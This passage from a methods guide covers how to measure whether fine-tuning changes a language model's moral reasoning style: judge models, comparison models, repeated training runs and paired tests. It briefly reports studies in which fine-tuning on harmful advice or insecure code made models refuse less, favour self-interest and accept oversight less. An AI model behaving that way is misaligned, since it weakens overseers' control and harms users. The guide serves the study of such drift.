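Samway and colleagues also compared published versions of four models from before and after training on preference pairs. This is close to the comparison a study of reasoning style needs, although the preference data were general rather than philosophical. Utility rose in all four models, towards saving more people, while the rationale score fell in three of them, towards duty. In OLMo 2 13B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, utility rose from 0.59 to 0.65 and the rationale score fell from 0.04 to −0.10. The rationale score also fell in two larger models, from 0.26 to 0.15 in OLMo 2 32B and from −0.07 to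 −0.12 in Tülu 3 70B, but it rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the smallest model, Instella 3B.

OLMo 2 13B's reasons and decisions did not necessarily move in opposite directions. The rationale score averages over all the problems and utility only over those with unequal groups, so the two changes may have happened on different cases. Even on the same cases, they needn't conflict, because treating everyone as equal counts as a duty-based rationale, and models that cited it more often tended to save the larger group more often. A low utility score can also reflect a preference for whichever option comes first. If every pair appears in both orders, a model that always picks the first option scores 0.5, so a rise from 0.59 to 0.65 could mean only that the order mattered less. The comparison is good evidence that rationale and verdict scores can move separately, but weak evidence about preference training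 in general, since it rests on three answers per problem and one trained model of each kind, and the four models disagreed.

Labels of this kind can reflect a rationale's wording instead of its argument when a phrase comes from a theory but the argument does not. One answer in the study described its perspective on a choice between two criminals and two women as utilitarian, then called the decision essentially random. The judging model labelled it as equal treatment and random choice, which fits the argument better than "utilitarian" does. Other cases have no clear answer. "We owe protection to the weak" sounds like duty and "the weak would suffer most" sounds like outcomes, but training on a lot of Kant could move a model from the second phrase to the first without changing how it decides. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some rationales could belong to either theory.

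### When models label their own reasons

Madur avoided a judging model by asking each model to name its own framework, such as utilitarian, deontological or care ethics. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of scenarios where the most common answer differed between thinking mode off and on. The other columns compare the framework each model named with its reasoning text, in which Madur counted terms typical of each framework, such as "categorical imperative".

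| Model | Verdict changed (%) | Framework changed (%) | Reasoning texts with a typical word | Label matched the words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 | 25 of 286 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 | 298 of 298 | 92 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 | 264 of 265 | 90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 | 91 of 200 | 58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 | 296 of 296 | 92 |

The framework label changed more often than the verdict in every model, but the labels were also noisier. No framework's share clearly rose or fell in any model, so thinking mode seems to have changed some labels without changing any model's general approach.

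Verdicts hardly changed overall. Agreement between the five models' verdicts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.78 with thinking off and 0.79 with it on. Madur also looked separately at the 21 scenarios on which the models disagreed with thinking off. With thinking on, the average number of model pairs that agreed on these scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. Regression to the mean would have produced some of that rise anyway, because Madur chose these scenarios for their disagreement. On the other 79, where all five models had agreed with thinking off, agreement fell slightly, as regression to the mean would predict.

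Self-chosen labels are especially risky after fine-tuning on philosophy, since the training texts may name many theories. A model could learn to call its reasons Kantian without changing them. Madur advises against relying on such labels unless researchers have checked them against the reasoning.

### Profiles and word counts

A profile scores an answer on several dimensions at once, which suits the mixed reasons that models usually give. In *Mapping Moral Reasoning in LLMs*, Mahajan gave each answer a profile over eleven ethical frameworks. He split the answers into sentences and used a small language model to measure each sentence's similarity to three to five example statements of each framework. He added counts of moral keywords, weighted at 0.4, and scaled the eleven results to sum to one. He then grouped 90 answers from three models and three scenarios into three styles, which he called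 rule-based, balanced and pragmatic.

Nobody checked these profiles against human readings, and both of their components are sensitive to wording. A sentence written in Kant's style will resemble a sample statement of Kantian ethics whatever it argues. When Mahajan removed the keywords, the new groups agreed only moderately with the old ones, scoring 0.475 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical grouping. The three models' profiles were almost equally broad. The models differed clearly only in how often they used moral terms and connecting words such as "because" and "therefore", and those could easily be differences in register.

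Word counts are easy to run and repeat, but they depend on vocabulary and length. In Madur's study, Claude tended to paraphrase moral concepts without naming them, so its reasoning rarely contained the typical words. Fukui (2026), in *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?*, had groups of ten AI agents talk to each other under growing social pressure and counted phrases that might indicate moral thought. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to other agents by name or circumstance 265 times per simulation and Qwen3 123 times, but Qwen3 did so slightly more often per 1,000 characters (2.72 times versus 2.37).

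Fukui also measured how much each model repeated the wording of its ethical instructions. GPT-4o mini repeated the most in nearly every condition, yet used the fewest phrases that suggest deliberation, such as "another option would be". Across 24 combinations of model, instruction and language, repeating the instructions did not detectably correlate with using such phrases. This fits the idea that a model can adopt the vocabulary of its instructions without reasoning differently, although the measure of deliberation was an unvalidated keyword count.

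Word counts are most useful as a measure of register alongside the rationale score. If "duty" and "ought" become more common after fine-tuning but the rationale score doesn't change, the simplest explanation is a change of register.

### Model judges and how to check them

A language model that scores the reasons in each answer can account for context, paraphrase and negation, which a word list misses. But its scores can also depend on how the answer is presented. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judging models preferred a version with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content in 73 to 97 per cent of pairs, while two people preferred it in 57 per cent on average. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that scores also change with the order of the scoring rules and the labels for the scores. These findings concern ratings of quality. A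 model may be more reliable when it only has to detect whether an answer mentions a promise, but researchers should check this for each study.

The first precaution is to blind the judge by presenting the answers in random order, under one fixed prompt and without the models' names. Sadasivan found that using different prompts for the two models can make a model seem improved when it isn't. Blinding isn't enough, because the judge may still recognize which model wrote an answer from its register.

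Masking removes the words that state the verdict, because a judge that reads "save the five" may assume that the reason was the number of lives. Samway and colleagues gave their judge only the reasoning, but the reasoning often stated the decision too. Researchers who evaluate explanations in other tasks call a similar problem label leakage. *RORA* (2024) points out that a bad rationale can score very well just by restating the answer. Masking can't remove every clue, since reasons usually favour one side. *REV* (2022) describes an earlier method that sorts explanations by whether they give away the answer and averages the scores across the groups. A before-and-after study could similarly compare only answers that reached the same verdict on the same case. If the fine-tuned model's reasons still differ, the judge can't have inferred the difference from the verdicts.

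Another model can remove register more thoroughly by rewriting every answer in plain prose of about the same length before the judge sees it. The closest published test I know of is in mathematics, so it's only a guide. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes 72 student solutions to which a judging model had given badly wrong grades. After a rewrite into a standard format that kept the logic, 88.9 per cent of the grades were still badly wrong, so presentation wasn't the main cause of the errors. If a change in moral rationales remains after a similar rewrite, register probably isn't its main cause either.

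However, the rewriting can distort the reasons. For example, an answer might say that Nadia may speak because Tom had no right to ask for her promise. A careless paraphrase might say that the danger outweighs the promise, which turns a reason about obligations into a comparison of harms. People should therefore compare a sample of the rewritten answers with the originals.

Rewriting in the opposite direction may be even more informative. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests whether judging models score the same scientific ideas differently when they are written in different styles. To run a similar test on moral reasons, a researcher could rewrite the base model's answers in the register of the training texts, keeping every reason the same. If this alone raised the score for obligations by an average of 8 points, most of a 10-point rise after fine-tuning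 would come from register.

Human readers provide the final check on a judging model, and their agreement with each other limits how accurate the model can be expected to be. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, two people sorted 100 free-form answers into five kinds of verdict. Their agreement was 0.57 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. It rose to 0.76 when the question was only whether the narrator was at fault. Two raters reached 0.90 on whether a reasoning text included a recheck of its conclusion. Narrow questions such as "Does the answer say that Tom had no right to ask?" are likely to get more reliable answers than "Is this answer deontological?"

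The check should cover answers from both models in the comparison. Errors that are more common for the fine-tuned model can create the appearance of a change, while errors equally common for both mostly make a real change harder to detect. In the trolley study, about 85 per cent of the judge's labels matched a human reader's, and the judge found about 86 per cent of the rationales that the reader did. But one person supplied most of the human labels, covering 64 answers, and a second rated only eight. All the checked answers came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so the judge's accuracy on OLMo's answers is unknown.

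### Settling the scoring in advance

Every method above involves choices that can alter the result. Samway and colleagues plotted five ways of weighting the rationales in an answer before choosing one, and Mahajan chose the weight of 0.4 after comparing how well different weights grouped the same answers. Both choices were defensible, but picking the scheme that shows the clearest effect would make the p-value misleading. Madur reports a p-value of 0.026 for the increased agreement on the 21 disputed scenarios, and adds that the result wouldn't remain significant after correcting for the roughly 20 comparisons in the study.

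It is better to develop the scoring on a separate set of cases. Before collecting the real answers, the researcher then writes down the judge's prompt and version, how refusals will be treated, the main score, and the size of change that would count. The researcher can still include exploratory measures if the write-up labels them as exploratory, as Fukui does with the phrase counts.

A prediction also has to be tested on different answers from the ones that suggested it. Fukui preregistered three predictions based on earlier results from Llama in Japanese, then tested them on four models in two languages. All three held for Llama in Japanese, but those answers came from the earlier study that had suggested the predictions. In the other seven combinations of model and language, none of the predictions had statistically significant support after correction for multiple tests.

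## Choosing comparison models and repeating the training

A difference between a base model and a fine-tuned one can come from the arguments in the training texts, from their wording, or from the extra training itself. Researchers tell these causes apart by fine-tuning comparison models in the same way on other texts.

Suppose a researcher has 5,000 dilemmas, each answered in the style of a Victorian sermon. Every answer gives a verdict and then defends it by appealing to obligations. The researcher trains a model on them, and its rationale score for obligations rises by 13 points. The table lists seven comparisons that could help explain the rise.

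| Comparison model | Result that would help the claim about style | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | Scores lower than the fine-tuned model | Nothing changed |
| Trained on neutral text of equal length | No similar rise | Any fine-tuning would do this |
| Trained on the same style with unrelated content | No similar rise | The sermon style was enough |
| Trained on the same content in plain modern prose | A similar rise | The change depends on the sermon style |
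| Trained on the verdicts without reasons | No similar rise | The verdicts were enough |
| Trained on the verdicts with shuffled or fixed reasons | No similar rise | Any added text, or reasons that don't fit the case, would do |
| Base model prompted to adopt the style | A smaller rise | The model could already do this on request |

### What any fine-tuning does

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) shows why the base model is not a sufficient comparison. Kaplan fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Each training set mixed correct answers with a chosen share of subtly harmful ones. Kaplan then tested the models on other behaviour, such as whether they would refuse harmful requests or accept more resources than a task needed. The main reference was a model trained only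 on correct answers, with the same questions and the same amount of training.

With reasoning on, the base Qwen model refused 87 per cent of harmful requests. The model trained on correct advice refused 79 per cent, and the one trained entirely on harmful advice refused 62 per cent. Harmful advice therefore seems to have lowered refusals by 25 points compared with the base model, but by only 16 compared with the correct-advice model. The 9-point gap between the base and correct-advice models is within the noise, because this test had only 35 questions. Correct advice had a much larger effect elsewhere, lowering refusals by 19 points in Llama and by 31 in Qwen with reasoning off.

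"Neutral" text can therefore have effects of its own, so the comparison model should match the fine-tuned one in everything except the feature under study. That includes the length and format of the answers, the training settings and the number of training steps. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The study, which covered 12 open models, found that the misalignment appeared late in training, after the models had nearly finished learning the task. If a researcher stopped the neutral model early and trained the sermon model for much longer, a difference between them could come from the extra steps.

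### Separating style from content

An experiment with GPT-4.1 shows that the style of training text can change a model's political answers even when the content has little to do with politics. The experimenter had a smaller model rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model labelled almost all the rewritten excerpts politically neutral, and more of the rest left-leaning than right-leaning. After training on the rewritten excerpts, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire about political views. Mixing them half and half with the originals reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

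The most likely explanation is that the model associates the style with a person and the person with political views. Similarly, a model trained on sermon-like prose about geology might start to answer questions about promises as a clergyman would. Its outlook would really have changed, but no argument in the training texts could have taught it that outlook. The experimenter gave each model the questionnaire ten times, which measures how much one trained model's answers vary but not how much they would differ after a second training run.

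Other researchers compared assertive with descriptive prose. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about the treatment of animals, each pair meant to differ in one feature of the writing, and trained two small models on each version with five random seeds. They then measured which of two prepared answers each model gave a higher probability, for example on whether to switch to cage-free eggs. Moral vocabulary moved both models towards the answer that favoured animals, while hedging and concrete sensory detail moved both away from it. One of the models scored lower on this measure than its base model after training on most of the sets, including several written in the more favourable style. Comparing it only with the base model would have suggested that those styles moved it away from the answer that favoured animals.

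However, some pairs differed in content as well as vocabulary. In one pair about an animal trapped in a ventilation shaft, the passage with moral vocabulary says that leaving it there is cruel, while the other warns of obstruction and contamination. These are different reasons for rescuing the animal, so a model trained on the first passage could have learned the reason as well as the vocabulary.

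Even a faithful paraphrase can change how well a model learns. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that models improved more on reasoning tasks when a language model had paraphrased the human-written solutions used for training. The proposed explanation is that the paraphrases were closer to what the models would have written themselves. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* reports that, in mathematics, small models learned less from solutions that a stronger model had refined than from a selection of their own. The benefit returned when the solutions kept the stronger model's corrections but stayed close to the small model's own way of writing. The plain-prose version of the sermons might therefore produce a bigger change than the originals simply because it is easier to learn.

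Surface features can also distort a comparison when nobody varies them deliberately. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo emergent misalignment almost immediately. After the researchers evened out a surface difference in the data without changing its meaning, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

Training on each combination of style and content separates the two more cleanly than any single comparison. Here are invented results, given as the rise in the rationale score over the base model:

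| Style of the training texts | Unrelated subjects | Moral arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Plain modern prose | 2 | 9 |
| Sermon | 6 | 13 |

The neutral comparison, plain text on unrelated subjects, accounts for 2 points. The moral arguments add 7 points in either style, and the sermon style adds 4 with either kind of content. If the figure for moral arguments in sermon style had been 20 instead of 13, the extra 7 points would come from combining the two. The three comparison models also have to be scored with a judge that has passed the previous section's checks on register. Otherwise, the 4 points for style may come from the judge.

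### Removing or replacing the reasons

Training on verdicts alone can change more than the verdicts. Cocola (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to choose the riskier of two options and answer with a single letter. The trained model became more likely to prefer a high-risk career, a bustling weekend festival and "alternative conspiracy media", although the training data never mentioned conspiracies. The effect was weaker when the training choices were abstract lotteries with random probabilities and payoffs.

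Cocola's test was small and multiple-choice, so it doesn't show whether the model's reasons changed. But it gives a strong reason to include the verdicts-only comparison, because a model trained only on the sermons' verdicts might infer what sort of person would give them and then produce that person's reasons. If its rationale score rose by the full 13 points, the written reasons would have been unnecessary for that gain.

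When the written reasons do make a difference, it could come from what they say about the case or just from the longer answers. Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, tested this with a small model of 400 million parameters that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. They trained it to write its verdict first and a one-sentence reason afterwards. At test time the reason can't affect the verdict, which the model has already written, so any benefit must come from training. They then replaced the reasons in the training answers:

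| Training answer | Training runs | Accuracy (%) | Harmless prompts flagged as unsafe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 15 | 78.7 | 66.0 |
| Verdict and one fixed sentence | 15 | 78.2 | 58.1 |
| Verdict and a reason from any other prompt | 15 | 80.3 | 44.3 |
| Verdict and a reason from another prompt with the same verdict | 14 | 81.1 | 40.7 |
| Verdict and the prompt's own reason | 9 | 82.7 | 29.1 |

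Accuracy here is the average of the accuracy on safe prompts and the accuracy on unsafe prompts. The harmless prompts in the last column look harmful. The fixed sentence was about as long as an average reason but didn't improve accuracy, so length alone doesn't explain the gain. Training on reasons borrowed from other prompts produced about half the gain, so some of it came from reasons that fit the prompt and some from training on varied reasons even when they didn't fit. Borrowing only from prompts with the same verdict added another 0.8 points, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.6, so it may be due to chance.

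The overall gain of 4 points may also be an overestimate. The verdict-only model did 1.7 points better when Alderete and colleagues halved its learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), but they didn't retrain the model with reasons at that rate. Comparison models need as much tuning as the model under study.

For the sermons, the equivalent is to pair each defence with a different dilemma that has the same verdict. These mismatched answers would keep the sermon style, the length, the moral vocabulary and the general preference for obligations. If a model trained on them gained as much as the original, the training would have taught it to talk about obligations but not to identify which ones a case involves.

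Work on mathematical reasoning gives some idea of how far form can carry a model. Lippmann and Yang (2025), in *Style over Substance*, trained three models on worked solutions from R1, a reasoning model that often stops to check itself. They also had GPT-4o, which lacks that training, imitate the form of such solutions by following a template with phrases like "Wait" and "Let me double-check". In a third set, they altered the imitations so that they ended in wrong answers. The figures are percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems:

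| Training data | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 8B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.4 | 52.8 | 76.8 |
| R1's solutions | 68.4 | 78.2 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4o's imitations | 64.2 | 77.0 | 83.4 |
| Imitations altered to end wrongly | 48.2 | 62.8 | 80.2 |
| Answers only | 40.6 | 56.2 | 78.8 |

Training on imitations with wrong final answers still helped, and on these problems it helped more than training on correct answers without any working. Lippmann and Yang point out that the altered solutions are correct until the final answer. The models could therefore have improved by learning valid steps rather than by copying the style. To test the effect of style alone, a researcher would also have to put errors in the steps while keeping the phrases that suggest careful checking.

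A model can also learn the form of reasoning without the rule behind it. *Hán Dān Xué Bú (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* reports on 14 models and finds that the length of a teacher model's reasoning rises with how hard people find a problem (a correlation of 0.64). Models trained on the teachers' solutions copied the length but largely lost this relationship. A model trained on sermons might similarly learn to reason at length about every promise, even a trivial one.

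### Prompting the base model

Prompting alone may produce some of what fine-tuning seems to teach. When Lippmann and Yang put their template into GPT-4o's prompt, its score on MATH500 rose from 75.4 to 81.2 per cent without any training. A researcher with the sermon model should likewise prompt the base model to answer as a Victorian clergyman, perhaps with a few sample answers. If this raises the rationale score by 13 points, fine-tuning has made the model default to a way of answering it already had. That can still count as a change in reasoning style, but not as a new ability.

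Prompting and training sometimes have different effects. Kaplan gave Qwen, without fine-tuning, a conversation containing 100 exchanges in which the model appeared to have given harmful medical advice. Its score on questions about acquiring resources was within 1 percentage point of its score after 100 exchanges with correct advice, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice had lowered that score by 12 points. But after the harmful exchanges, the model left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning, compared with none after the correct exchanges. Kaplan tried this only with reasoning on, which can hide a large change, as the next results show.

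### What Kaplan's instrument could detect

Kaplan calls the method an instrument because it includes an estimate of its own precision. Two of its three tests, self-interest and acceptance of human oversight, use 30 questions in six wordings each. Another language model labels each answer as acceptable or not. Drift is the difference in the percentage of acceptable answers between a fine-tuned model and the 0 per cent model.

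To check for false alarms, Kaplan sampled every model twice and compared the two sets of answers. On self-interest, the 95 per cent interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, which is what chance would produce. Relabelling 600 answers gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time. Most of the noise came from variability in the models' answers, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge would.

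Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift the method would detect 80 per cent of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. For Qwen with reasoning on, this was about 3 points on self-interest. It was 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, and 11 to 23 points on the harmful requests. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

The known shares of harmful advice then served as a test of the instrument. These are the changes in self-interest, in percentage points:

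| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning phase) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, the instrument didn't detect the effect of training data that was three-quarters harmful, even though the same model was 30 points worse with reasoning off. Nearly all of Qwen's answers were acceptable when it reasoned first, which left little room for differences, but this explains only part of the 30 points. A study of moral reasoning should therefore test the fine-tuned and comparison models in both modes.

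Another reason to report the change separately for each type of case is that an overall score could have hidden it. In a preliminary run across seven kinds of behaviour, the total fell by only 2.6 points, within the noise, while self-interest fell by about 18. Kaplan's labels record only whether an answer is acceptable, not the reasons given for it.

A researcher could usefully copy the graded shares by replacing a quarter, half and three-quarters of the plain answers with sermon answers to the same dilemmas. A rise that grows with the share of sermons is harder to attribute to one odd training run than a single difference is. Kaplan's internal measurements also changed after training on correct advice, a problem discussed in "Looking for a common change inside the model".

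### Why the training run is the unit

Kaplan's intervals describe variation across questions. Kaplan trained most of the models once, but trained Qwen at 75 per cent and both models at 100 per cent twice. The repeats gave similar results (−12.1 and −12.4 for Qwen at 100 per cent with reasoning on), but two runs are too few to give a good estimate of how often a run goes wrong.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, and the three models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent. That 7.7-point spread was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

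The language of the reasoning, by contrast, was Greek in all three runs. Some scores vary more between runs than others, so a researcher can't use the variation in one measure to estimate the variation in another. In the experiments by Alderete and colleagues, accuracy typically had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points between runs, but the share of harmless prompts flagged as unsafe varied by 13 to 18 points. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes repeating the training with three random seeds to measure how much chance affects a model's cognitive biases, and notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

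More prompts can't make up for too few training runs, because all the answers from one model share the effects of random variation in its training. Suppose the rationale score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points, and sampling a limited number of answers adds a standard error of 2 points. The total standard error from one run is √(16 + 4), or about 4.5 points. Collecting ten times as many answers from that model reduces it only to about 4.0, while training four models and collecting the original number of answers from each reduces it to about 2.2.

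A permutation test on whole training runs shows the same limit. With one run of each, there are two ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 1/2, however many prompts are used. With three runs of each, there are 20 ways to choose which three carry the sermon label, so the smallest one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and reaching it requires all three sermon models to score above all three comparison models. With four of each, the minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014. A two-sided test doubles these minimums, so three runs of each can't reach 0.05.

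Using more neutral models than sermon models can help. If a laboratory already has six neutral models trained from the same base model with the same settings, training three new sermon models brings the smallest possible one-sided p-value to 1/84. Pairing runs by seed, so that both models in a pair see their examples in the same order, may reduce the noise. But the test can then swap labels only within pairs, so the smallest possible p-value with four pairs is 1/16, and getting below 0.05 takes at least five.

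Having enough runs to make a small p-value possible also does not guarantee that a test will detect a real effect. Assuming the true standard deviation was the 4.4 points they observed, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs of each kind to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 6.3 points, and about 40 for 3.2 points. They did not have the resources for either. A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain, so the number of runs needed could be much lower or higher. Alderete and colleagues cite simulations in which comparisons with one run of each kind missed three out of four real improvements and reported a false one about one time in ten.

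A researcher who can train only one model of each kind can still use the methods in "Testing whether the change runs the same way across cases" to test whether the two models differ, but the conclusion applies only to those two models.

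## Testing whether the change runs the same way across cases

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on texts about duty, then scores it and its base model on 12 cases. The duty score is a rationale score like the one in earlier sections, the weight out of 100 that a model's reasons give to obligations. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
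|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 30 | 34 | 36 | 38 | 40 | 41 | 43 | 44 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 90 |
| Fine-tuned | 52 | 55 | 57 | 66 | 58 | 60 | 54 | 63 | 68 | 59 | 62 | 66 |
| Change | 22 | 21 | 21 | 28 | 18 | 19 | 11 | 19 | 22 | 11 | 12 | −24 |

The average rose from 45 to 60. Eleven cases moved towards duty by 11 to 28 points, but case 12 moved 24 points away from it. Perhaps case 12 is about whether a witness may lie under oath to spare a friend, and the base model's reasons were already almost all about duty.

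This example uses the base model for comparison to keep things simple. The same calculations work with a comparison model instead, and using one would also remove the effects that any fine-tuning has.

### Four tests of direction

The paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error. The 12 changes have a standard deviation of 13.3, so the standard error is 13.3/√12, or 3.84, and t is 15/3.84, or 3.91. With 11 degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.002. The 95 per cent interval for the average change is 6.6 to 23.4 points.

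Analyzing the change on each case is more precise than comparing the two models' averages as if they came from unrelated sets of cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the gain in precision. If both models' scores vary equally from case to case, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of the estimated difference. The correlation here is 0.54, but the gain is smaller because the base model's scores vary much more than the fine-tuned model's. Ignoring the pairing would raise the standard error from 3.84 to 4.66.

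The sign test uses only the direction of each change. If every case were equally likely to move either way, all 4,096 patterns of rises and falls would be equally likely, and at least 11 cases would move the same way in 26 of them. The p-value is 26/4,096, or 0.006.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the size of each change. It ranks the changes from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, then adds up the ranks of the rises and the falls separately. Case 12 has the second-largest change, so its rank is 11. The ranks add up to 11 for the falls and 67 for the rises, which gives a p-value of about 0.03.

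The sign-flip test is a permutation test that swaps the base and fine-tuned labels within each case. Of the 4,096 ways to do this, 30 give an average change of at least 15 points in either direction, so the p-value is 30/4,096, or 0.007.

All four tests assume that the cases are independent. They differ in what else they need:

| Test | p-value | Further assumption | What a small p-value suggests |
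|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t | 0.002 | Changes are roughly normal, or there are many cases | The average change is not zero |
| Sign | 0.006 | None about the size of the changes | More than half of such cases move towards duty |
| Wilcoxon | 0.03 | Changes are symmetric around their centre | The centre is not zero |
| Sign-flip | 0.007 | Without an effect, each case's two scores could equally well have come in the other order | Fine-tuning changed something, probably the average |

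Case 12 makes the assumptions of normality and symmetry doubtful, because its change is 39 points below the average while every other case is within 13 points of the average. The sign-flip test's assumption is safer, since it holds if the researcher draws the same number of answers from both models. Strictly, though, that test's null hypothesis is that fine-tuning changed nothing on any case. Using it to test the average change requires assuming symmetry again.

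These results are good evidence of a typical change towards duty, but not of a uniform one. The sign test would give the same p-value if the eleven rises had ranged from 1 point to 60. The t-test doesn't show that the change is uniform either, since quite different patterns of change can have the same average.

A clear average can also have real exceptions. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, reanalysed an experiment in which 58 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted left or right. On average, they responded 85 milliseconds faster to slight right tilts than to slight left ones, with a t of 8.21. Yet the data favoured a statistical model that let people differ in direction over one that gave everybody the same direction, by about 1,700 to 1. The evidence about who the exceptions were was much weaker. Six people were more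 likely to have a leftward bias than a rightward one, but the odds reached 10 to 1 for only one of them.

Tests of the average have the opposite weakness, because they can miss effects that run in different directions and cancel out. In *Individual differences do not mask effects of unconscious processing*, Yaron, Faivre and colleagues (2025) simulated 15 people who all had a real effect, some positive and some negative. The t-test gave a p-value of 0.30, even though 80 per cent of the people showed a significant effect when tested individually.

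To find such effects, they repeatedly split each person's trials in half at random and recorded how often both halves showed an effect in the same direction. They then applied this sign consistency test to 136 results whose average effect was not significant, drawn from several areas of psychology, and found an effect in 85 of them. A researcher could split a model's answers to each case in the same way, but a positive result would show only that fine-tuning had changed the model's answers to some cases, not that it had produced a shared reasoning style.

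### Testing for a uniform shift

Even if fine-tuning had moved every case by exactly 15 points, the measured changes would differ from case to case, because each score comes from a limited number of answers. The first step is therefore to work out how much they would differ by chance.

Suppose the duty scores of single answers to one case have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score in the table is the average of 50 answers. Each score then has a standard error of 20/√50, or 2.8 points. The change combines two such scores, so its standard error is √2 times larger, or 4 points. (Rouder and Haaf do the same sum for response times. With 100 trials per condition, noise alone adds about 28 milliseconds to the measured effects of single people, when the average effect is often only about 50.)

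Cochran's Q compares the observed differences between changes with this noise. It comes from meta-analysis, the statistical combination of separate studies, and *From review to synthesis* gives the formula. With cases in place of studies, it is:

Q = Σ (dᵢ − d̄)² / vᵢ

Here dᵢ is the change on case i, vᵢ is the square of its standard error, and d̄ is the average change, weighted toward the more precisely measured cases. If the true change is the same on every case, Q follows a chi-square distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so its expected value is n − 1.

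The squared deviations in the example add up to 1,942, and every vᵢ is 16, so Q is about 121. Under a uniform shift, the expected value of Q is 11. The p-value is far below 0.001, which rules out a uniform shift across the 12 cases.

Case 12 contributes 1,521 of the 1,942. Without it, the average change is 18.5 points and Q falls to 17.7 on 10 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of 0.06. Q often misses real differences when there are few studies, and according to *Heterogeneity in Meta-Analyses of Genome-Wide Association Investigations*, researchers usually use a threshold of 0.10 for it instead of 0.05. By that threshold, even the other eleven changes differ by more than chance would explain.

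Q has the opposite problem when there is a lot of data. If the researcher drew 200 answers per score instead of 50, the noise variance would fall from 16 to 4, and the same real differences among the eleven cases would give a Q of about 41. A related statistic, I², is the percentage of the variation that noise doesn't explain. It is calculated as (Q − df)/Q, where df is the degrees of freedom, and is 91 per cent for all 12 cases and 43 per cent for the eleven. But I² also tends to grow as the measurements become more precise, as *Disentangling the GRADE Domains of Inconsistency and Imprecision* describes.

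It is more useful to estimate the standard deviation of the true changes in points. In meta-analysis this is called τ (tau). When every case has the same standard error, a simple estimate is the observed variance of the changes minus the noise variance, followed by a square root:

| | Average change | Observed SD | Estimated τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 cases | 15.0 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| Without case 12 | 18.5 | 5.3 | 3.5 |

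A τ of 3.5 around an average of 18.5 would be close enough to uniform for most purposes. But an estimate from eleven cases is imprecise, and failing to reject uniformity doesn't establish it. Kaplan addresses a similar problem in the drift study by reporting an equivalence bound whenever two models seem the same. The bound is the smallest range around zero that contains the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference, and it shows how large a difference the study could have missed.

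The same approach gives an interval for τ. If the true changes are normally distributed, the 90 per cent interval for the eleven cases runs from 0 to about 7.5 points. If τ were 7.5 points, most true changes would lie between 4 and 33 points. The eleven cases are therefore good evidence that the changes share a direction, but rather weak evidence that they share a size. A researcher who wants to claim a uniform shift should state in advance the largest τ that would still count as uniform, then show that the whole interval lies below it.

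Researchers can also look for real differences between cases without assuming normality. They split the answers from both models into two halves and calculate each case's change in each half. If the shift is uniform, only noise makes a case's change larger or smaller than average. The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so the two sets of changes should be uncorrelated. They can test the correlation by shuffling the cases in one half, provided the noise is about equally large on every case.

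A large Q is a reason to look for features of the cases that explain the differences. The obvious candidate is case 12's high base score, but one case can't show that high base scores cause falls. To test this, the researcher would need several more cases on which the base model already reasons mostly from duty. "Testing whether answers have become more alike" describes the tests for that pattern.

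### A model with a separate change for every case

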